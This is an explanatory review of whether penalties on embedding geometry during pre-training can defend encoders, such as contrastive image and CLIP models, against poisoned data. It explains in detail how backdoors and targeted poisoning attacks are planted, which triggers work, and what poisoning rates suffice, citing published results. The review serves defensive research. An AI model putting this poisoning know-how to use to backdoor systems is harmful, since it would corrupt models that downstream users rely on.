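# Embedding space regularisation during pre-training as a defence against corrupted data

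## What is embedding space regularisation, and what is it meant to defend against?

Embedding space regularisation during pre-training is meant to limit how much a small amount of bad data can distort what a machine-learning model learns. Modern models turn each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and inputs with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. Developers add a term to the training objective that favours some arrangements of the embeddings over others, and they hope it will preserve the arrangement even when some training examples are wrong or malicious.

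The phrase "embedding space regularisation" can describe several families of methods, some of which researchers built to improve embeddings rather than to defend against attacks. Interest in using these methods for defence comes from developers now scraping more training data from the web than anyone can check by hand. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker with a limited budget could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

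### Encoders, embeddings and pre-training

An encoder *f* is the part of a model that maps an input *x* to an embedding *f(x)*, typically a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors lie in the embedding space, where distance or angle represents similarity. A good image encoder learns, without hand-written rules, to place two photographs of Labradors close together and a photograph of a bridge far from both.

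Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, usually on unlabelled data. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence, in which developers pre-train an encoder, then either train it further on a labelled task (fine-tuning) or leave it unchanged and train a small prediction head on top. Because one encoder can serve many such tasks, a lasting distortion of its embedding space (representation corruption) can pass into classifiers whose builders never saw the bad data.

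The word "embedding" has two meanings in language models. A language model stores one vector, called a token embedding, for every token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors are the rows of a large table, and the model looks up the relevant rows before it computes anything else. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) describes an attack that changes only the row for a rare trigger word and no other parameter in the model. "Embedding" can also mean an encoder's output, which depends on the whole input. The token "bank" has one row in the table, but "river bank" and "bank loan" should produce quite different outputs. Constraining the table is therefore a different defence from constraining the outputs, and evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

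### Adding a penalty to the objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. A regularised loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> measures how badly the model does at its training task. *R*, the regulariser, measures how far the solution strays from a property the developer prefers, and λ (lambda) sets how much task performance the developer will give up to get that property. The most familiar regulariser is weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) used it in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, with a coefficient of one millionth. An embedding regulariser has the same form, but developers compute *R* from the embeddings of a batch of inputs rather than the parameters. Some methods replace the penalty with a hard limit, or change the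 training procedure to much the same effect.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between task loss and penalty. Suppose encoder A has a task loss of 0.48 and a penalty of 2.0, because a few poisoned images have moved a cluster out of place. Encoder B has a slightly higher task loss of 0.52, but its penalty is only 0.5. With a penalty weight λ of 0.01, the totals are 0.50 for A and 0.525 for B, so training favours the corrupted encoder. With λ at 0.1, they are 0.68 and 0.57, so training favours B. If λ is very large, the task loss has little effect on the total, and the best solution may be an encoder whose embeddings are well arranged but carry little information about the images.

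The example also assumes that corruption raises *R*, and the defence depends on this assumption. If the attacker's arrangement of embeddings has as low a penalty as an uncorrupted one, no value of λ will separate them.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, gives the idea some general support. It reports that stronger regularisation can limit the influence of poisoned examples, and that regularisation settings affect how well a backdoor works. But these remarks concern regularisation broadly, and do not establish that penalising embeddings during pre-training has the same effect.

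### Contrastive learning

Much of the relevant research uses contrastive learning, a form of pre-training that pulls together the embeddings of matching inputs and pushes the rest apart. It needs no labels, because the matches come from the data. Chen and colleagues created matching inputs by altering each image twice, with random crops, colour changes and blur. The two altered versions, or views, form a positive pair, and the views of all the other images in the batch serve as negatives. With 8,192 images in a batch, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. OpenAI's CLIP instead pairs images with their captions.

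The usual loss is InfoNCE, which takes its name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For one input, called the anchor, with embedding *u*, a positive *v*<sub>0</sub> and negatives *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>K</sub>, the version that Erol and colleagues give is:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

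Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the cosine similarity between *u* and *v*<sub>i</sub>, which runs from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the positive when choosing the anchor's true partner from the candidates. Training averages the loss over many anchors.

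In a small example, the anchor is a crop from a photograph of a dog. The positive is another crop of the same photograph, with a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, and the two negatives are a bridge at 0.3 and a bowl of soup at 0.1. With τ at 0.5, the three exponentials are about 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22. The positive's share is 4.95 out of 8.00, or 62%, and the loss is 0.48. If training raises the positive's similarity to 0.95 and lowers those of the bridge and the soup to 0 and −0.2, the share rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

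If the original similarities stay the same but the data pair the dog with the bridge, as a wrong caption might in image–text training, the loss rises to 1.48, and the quickest way to lower it is to move the dog towards the bridge. InfoNCE, which supplies *L*<sub>task</sub> here, does not test whether a pair should match, so any such test has to come from the regulariser or from elsewhere in the training pipeline.

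Chen and colleagues passed the encoder's output through a small extra network, the projection head, and applied the loss to the result. They discarded the head after training. A penalty on the projected vectors therefore has only an indirect effect on the embeddings people later use.

### Attacks and accidents

Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in training data, and attackers do it with different aims. Vassilev and colleagues use the term availability poisoning for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. In an early example, researchers designed an attack that pads spam with long runs of words from legitimate email, so that a spam filter trained on it blocks more real messages. Such damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, so it is easier to notice than damage from other kinds of poisoning.

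Targeted poisoning aims at one particular input, or a handful. The attacker might want a face-recognition system to mistake one photograph of one person for somebody else, and need no other errors. When a pre-trained encoder is poisoned, the error appears later, in a classifier built on it. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (2021) describes an attack on contrastive learning that makes the downstream classifier assign a label the attacker chose to a test input the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

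A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The first well-known example, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a target class, the category the attacker wanted triggered inputs to fall into. The classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Contrastive pre-training has no labels to change, so an attacker has to get the model to embed triggered inputs where the target class lies. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, since both leave most inputs unaffected. A backdoor has a wider reach than other targeted attacks because it works on any input to which someone can attach the trigger, not only on inputs the attacker picked in advance.

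Web data also contain plenty of errors that nobody planted, such as captions that describe the wrong picture, mangled text and duplicated pages. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures without an adversary outside their taxonomy, which is reasonable for a document about attacks, but a regulariser acts on every example regardless of how it went bad. The two problems still differ in difficulty. Random errors push embeddings in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can make every poisoned example push the same way. Success against noise is thus weak evidence of success against a person who is trying to get through. (Accidental errors can line up too, for instance when thousands of images from one website carry the same watermark.)

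### Measuring damage and cost

Most backdoor experiments report attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. To measure it, researchers typically add the trigger to test images from outside the target class and calculate the share that the model assigns to that class. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that performs well on clean data gives nobody a reason to look for a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) treats this combination as the defining feature of a backdoor.

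Both numbers are also needed to judge a defence, because a regulariser strong enough to ruin the encoder would still lower the attack success rate.

An encoder does not classify anything on its own, so researchers commonly measure its accuracy with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its embeddings, and report the classifier's accuracy. The probe can only draw flat boundaries through the embedding space, so a good score means the encoder has already separated the categories. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best encoder from Chen and colleagues scored 76.5%. Researchers can also use the probe to measure how well an attack works by testing it on triggered images.

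### The entry in AATMF

The Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework (AATMF), a catalogue of 240 techniques for attacking AI systems, lists "embedding space regularization during pre-training" as a defence. Kai Aizen, an independent security researcher, released the framework's third version in February 2026. Aizen and Avraham Shemesh, his co-author and fellow founder of the small research group snailsploit, describe the framework in *About · the framework & the group* as a shared vocabulary for people who attack and defend AI systems.

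AATMF's entry *Self-Supervised Poisoning* covers the data language models learn from during pre-training. Aizen and Shemesh list four mitigations there. They mark data curation and provenance checks "HIGH". They mark embedding space regularisation "MEDIUM", along with removing duplicates and mixing data from independent crawls.

The entry does not define these marks. AATMF's *Detection & defense* has a table that gives each control a "bypass-resistance rating", a judgement of how well the control withstands attempts to get around it, but the table does not include embedding regularisation. "MEDIUM" in the entry probably also means moderate bypass resistance, but that is a guess. The mark is separate from the framework's risk scores, which grade attacks using some of the same words. Those scores are doubtful, because self-supervised poisoning has a score of 230, yet the published formula cannot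 produce more than about 174, even with all six factors at their maximum.

More important for anyone who wants to use the defence, the entry does not name a method, a penalty or an experiment. Aizen and Shemesh are more specific under another poisoning technique, where AATMF lists randomised smoothing and Krum, algorithms that a reader can look up and test. Embedding regularisation is also absent from the main controls for training poisoning in AATMF's mitigation chapter, which lists provenance tracking and the detection of anomalies in training metrics. The entry is a checklist item from two practitioners who think the idea is worth trying, and it is not evidence that the idea works.

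The NIST taxonomy offers little more. For availability attacks, Vassilev and colleagues recommend "robust training", which means changing the training algorithm so that bad examples count for less. Embedding space regularisation is a similar idea, but their examples are voting ensembles of models, loss functions that discard outliers, and added noise, none of which is a penalty on the embedding space.

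### Methods that fit the phrase

Some related work addresses a different problem. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a regulariser on a classifier's latent space (the space of its internal vectors), but the defender applies it after training, with a small set of trusted data, to repair a model that is already poisoned. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* reports that adversarial training during pre-training produces encoders whose downstream classifiers are more robust to inputs that someone alters while the model is in use. In that setting, the training data may be clean.

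That leaves a handful of mechanisms that act on embeddings during pre-training and could plausibly limit the effect of corrupted data:

- Spreading embeddings more evenly over the space (researchers call this uniformity) could make it harder for triggered inputs to gather in one tight cluster.
- Restricting which pairs the training aligns, meaning which ones it pulls together, could keep a poisoned image from ever moving towards its false caption.
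- Shaping the spectrum of the features, which is the way their variance divides among the directions of the space, or adding small perturbations to the embeddings, could stop the model from depending on a few fragile directions that bad data have created.
- Smoothing the features so that similar inputs get similar embeddings, or widening the gaps between groups, could mean that an attacker needs more poison to carry an input from one group to another.

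## How does corrupted data change what an encoder learns?

Whether any of these mechanisms can help depends on how corrupted data rearrange the embeddings. The effect is easiest to see with backdoors, because a researcher can add the trigger to any image and check where its embedding moves.

### How a backdoor forms without labels

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without false labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. If that class is Rottweilers and the trigger is a small coloured square, the backdoor forms as follows:

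1. Some photographs of Rottweilers in the training set carry the square.
2. Training takes two random views of each photograph and pulls their embeddings together.
3. One view may show the dog's head and the other its back, but the square looks much the same in both. Detecting the square is an easy way to match the views, so the encoder becomes good at it.
4. The encoder has only ever met the square alongside Rottweilers, and comes to embed it as part of what a Rottweiler looks like.
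5. Somebody later trains a classifier on clean, labelled images, and it learns that this region of the embedding space means "Rottweiler". A photograph of a bridge with the square on it now lands there too.

The embeddings are consistent with the hypothesis that the square's fixed appearance plays a role. When Saha and colleagues mapped the embeddings in two dimensions, triggered images sat beside the target class in the backdoored encoder but were scattered among all the classes in a clean one. The trigger moved images into a region of the embedding space rather than onto a single label, since in a test with 1,000 classes, the five labels most often assigned to triggered images were all dog breeds, including Doberman.

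This attack needs the trigger in both views. Saha and colleagues tested the alternative explanation, that the encoder links square and dog when one view contains the square and the other shows only the dog, by adding the trigger to just one view. The classifier then wrongly assigned an average of 52 triggered images to the target class, against 461 in the normal attack and 23 with a clean encoder.

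The attack also needs the trigger to appear consistently on images of the same class. Putting the square on 6,500 images from random classes lowered accuracy on triggered images by about five points, roughly the same loss as putting it on 650 images from a single class. Ordinary web noise changes the spectrum of the features more than it displaces any one cluster.

### Which training objectives are most vulnerable

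Saha and colleagues ran the attack on six pre-training methods, using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They poisoned 0.5% of the images and repeated the experiment with ten pairs of target class and trigger. The table gives the average number of triggered test images, out of about 5,000, that the classifier wrongly put in the target class.

| Method | Training task | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
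|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Predict one view's embedding from the other's, without negatives | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Match a view to another view and its nearest neighbours | 13 | 830 |
| MoCo v2 | Match two views, using other images as negatives | 23 | 461 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 13 | 82 |
| RotNet | Work out how far an image has been rotated | 49 | 63 |
| Jigsaw | Put shuffled pieces of an image in order | 47 | 58 |

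The attack badly affected only the three methods that align views. But avoiding alignment is not much of a defence in itself, since Jigsaw and RotNet, which don't align views, reached only about 20% accuracy on clean images, against 50% to 62% for the aligning methods. MAE, which also avoids alignment, reached about 65%. However, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole MAE model and trained only a linear classifier on the others, so they could not tell whether MAE's training task or the fine-tuning had protected it.

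The counts behind these averages also varied widely by target. For BYOL, they ranged from 289 when the target was a vacuum cleaner to 3,682 when it was a gas mask.

### Why alignment ties the trigger to the class

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, introduced CTRL, an attack that uses a faint pattern spread over the whole image, so that most random views retain it. They also explained the link between trigger and class with a simplified model. Suppose the embedding of a triggered image *x*<sub>∗</sub> is a weighted mix of the embeddings of the original image *x* and the trigger *r*:

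$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the mix. Real encoders behave like this only approximately. Training increases the similarity between two views of the triggered image, and if a plus sign marks the second view, that similarity expands to:

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]$$

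The first term compares the dog with the dog, and the second compares the trigger with the trigger. The bracket contains the similarity between the dog and the trigger, so training increases that too. With α at 0.3, the weights are 0.49 on the dog, 0.09 on the trigger and 0.21 on each of the two cross-similarities. The ordinary training objective, applied to a correctly matched pair, pulls the trigger and the class together.

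A stronger trigger is not always more effective. Li and colleagues proved that a triggered image from another class has an expected similarity to the target class of at least α − ε/(2(1−α)), where ε is a small number. With ε at 0.1, this lower bound is 0.04 when α is 0.1, rises to 0.55 when α is about 0.78, and falls below zero when α is 0.95. Their measurements show that the similarity itself also falls, which the bound alone does not prove. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of target-class images among the nearest neighbours of triggered images rose from zero to 100% and then dropped back towards zero. When the trigger is too strong, it obscures the target-class features in the poisoned images, so nothing keeps those images close to the rest of the target class.

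Li and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from invariance, which means that an encoder gives similar embeddings to different views of an image. Invariance usually improves robustness by helping the encoder ignore small changes to its inputs. If the researchers are right, a defence cannot simply remove invariance, because it also makes the embeddings useful.

### Poisoned and clean images become entangled

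*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much the same team, directly compares supervised and contrastive backdoors. The team used similar poisoned data for both kinds of training, at 1% of the training set, and chose training lengths that produced similar clean accuracy. The contrastive methods were BYOL, MoCo and SimCLR, the framework with two altered views and in-batch negatives described earlier. The datasets were ImageNet-100 and two collections of tiny photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

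With a trigger like CTRL's, the attack success rates were:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

BYOL was the least vulnerable of the three methods on the CIFAR datasets, although it had been the most vulnerable in tests by Saha and colleagues. Its lack of negative samples therefore does not by itself determine how easy it is to backdoor.

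To measure where the poison ended up, Li and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio. They took equal numbers of images from every class, added the same number of poisoned images as if these were one more class, and embedded them all. For each of 1,000 other clean images from the target class, they then found the *k* nearest neighbours in this collection. The ratio for a class *c* is:

$$ER(c) = \text{average of } \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ neighbours that belong to } c}{k}$$

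With 101 groups on CIFAR-100, random placement would give the poisoned group a ratio of about 1%. With MoCo, the ratio was about 31%, close to that of the target class, so a clean image from the target class was about as likely to have a poisoned image as a neighbour as another clean image from the same class. In supervised training, the poisoned group was no closer to the target class than unrelated classes were. A contrastive backdoor works only if the poisoned and target clusters overlap, whereas a supervised classifier can give separate clusters the same label.

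The training loss similarly differed between the two methods. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases to almost nothing within a few epochs (passes through the data). In contrastive training, the two fell at about the same pace, because the encoder has to learn the dog as well as the trigger from a poisoned photograph, which makes the photograph no easier to learn than usual. This is a problem for any method that identifies poisoned images by their loss and gives them less weight.

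Triggered images overlapped with the target class but still formed a much tighter cluster than any clean class. On a scale where the tightest group, here the triggered images, scored 0, every clean class scored at least 0.56.

### Alignment and compression

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, offer a geometric reason for that tightness. Let *u* be the embedding of a clean target-class image, scaled to length 1, and let *v* be the embedding of a triggered image from some other class. Any such *v* splits into two parts at right angles:

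$$v = (v\cdot u)\,u + v_\perp$$

The part along *u* is the alignment component. The remainder, *v*<sub>⊥</sub>, holds everything about the image that does not point towards the target. Writing *a* for *v*·*u*, the cosine similarity between the triggered image and the target is:

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

An attack can raise the similarity to the target by increasing *a* or by shrinking the remainder. Suppose *u* = (1, 0) and a triggered photograph of a panda has the embedding *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Its alignment component is (0.6, 0), its remainder is (0, 0.8), and its similarity to the target is 0.6. If the remainder shrinks to (0, 0.2) while *a* stays at 0.6, the similarity rises to 0.95.

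If a second triggered image, a photograph of a tree, starts at (0.6, −0.8), its cosine similarity to the panda is −0.28. After both remainders shrink to a length of 0.2, the similarity rises to 0.80. The remainders held the information that distinguished the panda from the tree, and the encoder now largely discards that information whenever the trigger is present.

The Noisy Alignment attack produces this compression by making training treat a view of an unrelated triggered image and a view of a target-class image as a positive pair. In the earlier one-view experiment, by contrast, the trigger did almost nothing, probably because both views still showed the same dog, so the encoder could match them without it. When one view shows a panda and the other a Rottweiler, the trigger is the only reliable clue that they belong together.

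In tests on ImageNet-100 by Chen and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 65% to 97% of triggered images, depending on the training method, compared with 34% to 70% for the original attack of Saha and colleagues. The embeddings of triggered images also varied less in directions away from *u*, as the account predicts. The attack changes alignment too, so these results don't prove that compression caused the higher success rate. A test on a small CLIP model comes closer to separating the effects of compression and alignment. All the triggered pictures had captions describing the target class. The success rate was 87% when the pictures showed that class and 100% when they showed other things, which is the only case that forces the encoder to disregard what the picture shows.

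*BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports that backdoored vision encoders concentrate their attention on the trigger, so masking other parts of the image barely changes the embedding. Once the masking disables the trigger, the embedding changes abruptly.

The distortion can reach images that have no trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) compared a clean encoder with one that Noisy Alignment had poisoned, using lorikeets as the target class. In the poisoned encoder, the embeddings of other birds had moved towards the target and flattened into a few directions, while those of unrelated classes had hardly moved. The comparison covers only one target class and one training method, but it is a reason to distrust overall clean accuracy as a check for representation corruption, because the average barely changes if only a few of 100 classes lose accuracy.

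### What a regulariser could push against

Embedding regularisation seems better suited to countering compression than any other part of an attack. A penalty on crowding would rise as the embeddings of the triggered panda and tree moved together, and a penalty on lost variance would rise as the part of each embedding that reflects the picture itself shrank. Either penalty would increase the encoder's loss when it ignored the picture behind the trigger.

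Regularisers have difficulty countering poison because it is rare and they are usually computed on one batch at a time. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a batch of 256 images contains 1.3 poisoned ones on average. Often a batch doesn't contain two poisoned images whose embeddings could crowd together, and one or two images have little effect on the variance of the whole batch. Larger batches help, since a batch of 8,192 images would contain about 41 poisoned ones.

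Useful encoders also compress, discarding much of the background so that they can recognise a Rottweiler on grass, sand or a sofa. A penalty that preserves information about the panda behind the trigger may also preserve information about the sofa behind the dog, which would reduce clean accuracy. A penalty also cannot simply push the poisoned cluster away from the target class, because without labels there is no way to distinguish the poisoned images from the target-class images entangled with them.

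Testing such a penalty also requires a dependable attack. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, re-ran six attacks in a common set-up. On CIFAR-10, the attack of Saha and colleagues succeeded between 13% and 39% of the time, while CTRL ranged from chance level on MoCo v2 to 98% on SimCLR. Both were close to chance on ImageNet-100, where Noisy Alignment still reached at least about 85%. Ordinary training choices explain part of the variation. Chen and colleagues found that leaving out blur, a common way of altering views, raised CTRL's success on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR from 22% to 81%. If a regulariser is tested alongside blur, the effect of the blur could easily be mistaken for that of the regulariser. Dai and colleagues also found that triggered images clustered together regardless of their original class,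 even where attacks rarely reached the target label, so a low success rate does not show that the embedding space is undamaged.

### Why image–text models are more exposed

In image-only training, both halves of a positive pair come from one picture. Image–text training takes its pairs from the web, so an attacker can supply a picture with a mismatched caption, which acts much like a false label.

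In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) measured how little poisoned data it takes to attack CLIP models trained on three million captioned images from the web. Their targeted attack tried to make the model assign one chosen image to one chosen class out of 1,000. It succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned image-caption pairs, or 0.0001% of the data. Their backdoor attack succeeded about 50% of the time with 300 pairs (0.01%). Neither attack significantly reduced accuracy on clean images.

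These rates apply to zero-shot classification, in which the model compares an image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This method involves no later training on trusted labels, which could interfere with the attack. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in this setting even when it failed through a linear probe.

A false pair does not always corrupt the image encoder, because the model can lower its loss by moving the image embedding towards the caption embedding, the caption embedding towards the image embedding, or both. But when many different captions refer to the target class, moving the image side is simpler than moving every caption. As a result, images with the trigger formed a cluster like those in image-only models. Two random clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.78 for two random images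 with the trigger.

The gap between image-only and image–text training is smaller when measured by the number of poisoned examples than by percentage. Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of their data, 50 times the rate in the CLIP backdoor, but that was 650 images against 300. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. When Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned examples and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to three million, the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With only 75, the backdoor weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. Image–text models stand out in targeted poisoning, which took three examples, far fewer than any of the image-only backdoors needed.

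Larger models were easier to backdoor as well. Models with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor, those with five million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did. These models are all tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue, but it gives developers no reason to expect that scale alone will reduce the effect of poisoned data.

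## Does spreading embeddings apart weaken a backdoor?

Several standard pre-training methods already penalise an encoder for crowding its embeddings together. These penalties may make simple backdoors somewhat harder to plant, but the evidence is indirect, and some attacks succeed despite them.

Researchers designed most of these penalties to prevent collapse, in which an encoder gives every picture the same embedding. This can happen when the encoder is trained only to give two views of a picture similar embeddings, because identical embeddings match perfectly even though they are useless. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the embeddings differ but occupy only some of the available dimensions. The compression that Chen and colleagues found in backdoored encoders looks like dimensional collapse confined to triggered images. This resemblance is the main reason to hope that a remedy for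 dimensional collapse might also help with the compression.

### The uniformity loss

The most direct penalty on crowding comes from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They scale every embedding to length 1, so that all of them lie on a sphere, and define:

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}\right]$$

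Here *x* and *y* are two inputs drawn independently from the data, 𝔼 averages over all such pairs, and *t* is a positive number that controls how fast the penalty fades with distance. A pair of nearly identical embeddings contributes almost 1 to the average and a distant pair contributes very little, so the loss falls as embeddings move apart. Wang and Isola proved that only a perfectly even spread over the sphere minimises it. Penalising the average similarity between pairs would not guarantee an even spread, because two tight clusters on opposite sides of the sphere would score just as well.

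Wang and Isola also showed that ordinary contrastive learning already contains a force of this kind. As the number of negatives *M* grows, the InfoNCE loss minus log *M* approaches:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\right]\right]$$

The first term, in which *x*<sup>+</sup> is the positive, rewards alignment. The second averages over unrelated inputs *x*<sup>−</sup> and is lowest when the embeddings are uniform. Wang and Isola valued uniformity because it preserves information about the data, and they did not discuss poisoning. But their theorem implies that SimCLR already spreads embeddings apart, and CTRL-style triggers still worked against it. Adding a uniformity loss to SimCLR would strengthen an effect that has not stopped these attacks.

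### Penalties on variance and covariance

Other methods do without negatives and control the statistics of a whole batch. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, combine a term that pulls matching views together with two penalties. For a batch *Z* of embeddings with *d* coordinates each, these are:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\max(0,\ \gamma - S_j) \qquad\qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

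Here *S*<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of coordinate *j* across the batch, γ is a target that Bardes and colleagues set to 1, and *C*<sub>ij</sub> is the covariance between coordinates *i* and *j*. The variance penalty *v* rises when a coordinate barely changes from one picture to the next. The covariance penalty *c* rises when two coordinates change together and so carry the same information.

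The variance penalty, *v*, penalises only variance that is too low. A poisoned cluster that sits away from the other embeddings increases the variance, so only the covariance penalty, *c*, can penalise it, and whether it does depends on the cluster's position. A cluster displaced along a single coordinate axis adds variance to that coordinate but no covariance.

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, use correlations between the two views instead:

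$$L = \sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

In this formula, *C*<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between coordinate *i* in the first view and coordinate *j* in the second. The first sum is small when each coordinate agrees across views, and the second is small when different coordinates are uncorrelated. With a linear probe on ImageNet, the full loss gave 71.4% accuracy, the first sum alone gave 57.3%, and the second alone gave 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. An encoder therefore learns nothing about images from decorrelation alone. It needs the first sum, the alignment term, which is also the term a backdoor exploits.

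### SIGReg

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) go further and prescribe the shape of the whole distribution. They want the embeddings to form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with equal variance in every direction, because developers do not know in advance which tasks people will use an encoder for. If the variance is unequal, a regularised linear probe will always have a larger systematic error on some task than it would with equal variances.

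Their penalty, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), checks the shape one direction at a time. It projects the embeddings onto many random directions and measures how far each set of projections is from a standard bell curve. For a single view, in the notation of Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, slightly simplified, the penalty is:

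$$R = \frac{\lambda n}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\int w(t)\left|\varphi_k(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt$$

The batch has *n* embeddings, which are projected onto *K* directions. The function φ<sub>k</sub> is the characteristic function of the projections onto direction *k*, a curve that fully describes their distribution. The target curve is that of a standard Gaussian, *e*<sup>−t²/2</sup>, and the weight *w(t)* keeps the integral finite. With infinitely many directions and unlimited data, only an isotropic Gaussian would match the target curve everywhere.

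Balestriero and LeCun designed SIGReg to prevent collapse without the tricks that earlier methods relied on, and an encoder trained with it reached 79% on ImageNet. In theory, it is the penalty most likely to respond to a poisoned cluster, because it should rise whenever the embeddings depart from the prescribed shape, whether their variance is too low or too high.

### How much a small cluster changes the penalty

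For embeddings of length 1, a pair with cosine similarity *s* contributes *e*<sup>2ts − 2t</sup> to the average inside the uniformity loss. In an invented example with *t* = 2, a pair with similarity 0.9 contributes 0.67 and a pair with similarity 0 contributes 0.018, so the closer pair contributes about 37 times as much.

Suppose that any two poisoned images have a similarity of 0.9 and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If 1% of the data is poisoned, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two poisoned images, and these pairs contribute less than 0.4% of the loss's sum over all pairs. A developer watching the loss would see nothing unusual. But the force on a poisoned embedding comes only from the pairs that include it. Other poisoned images account for 1% of those pairs and about 27% of their sum. They also all push the embedding in the same direction, out of the cluster, while the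 pushes from scattered clean images largely cancel.

If embeddings of length 1 spread evenly over 128 dimensions, the variance in each direction is 1/128, or 0.0078. If a poisoned cluster makes up a share *p* of the data and its centre is at distance 1 from the centre of the rest, it adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance along the line between the two centres.

| Poisoned share of data | Poison–poison pairs' share of the total uniformity average | Their share of one poisoned image's own average | Variance added, compared with 0.0078 |
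|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 27% | 0.0099 |
| 0.5% | 0.09% | 16% | 0.0050 |
| 0.01% | 0.00004% | 0.4% | 0.0001 |

When 1% of the training data is poisoned, the cluster of poisoned embeddings more than doubles the variance in its direction. At 0.01%, the rate at which Carlini and Terzis backdoored CLIP, the variance increases by about 1%, which would barely change a penalty on the covariance.

Sampling error also makes the 1% figure less encouraging. VICReg aims for a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, rather than scaling embeddings to length 1. If we scale up the same cluster to match and spread its offset equally across the 128 coordinates, it gives every pair of coordinates a covariance of about 0.0099. In a batch of 2,048, the size Bardes and colleagues used, chance alone gives two unrelated coordinates a covariance of around 0.022 in either direction. The cluster would add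 roughly 0.012 to *c*, compared with 0.062 from sampling error. Sampling error averages out over thousands of batches but the cluster's contribution does not, so weak pressure on the cluster remains.

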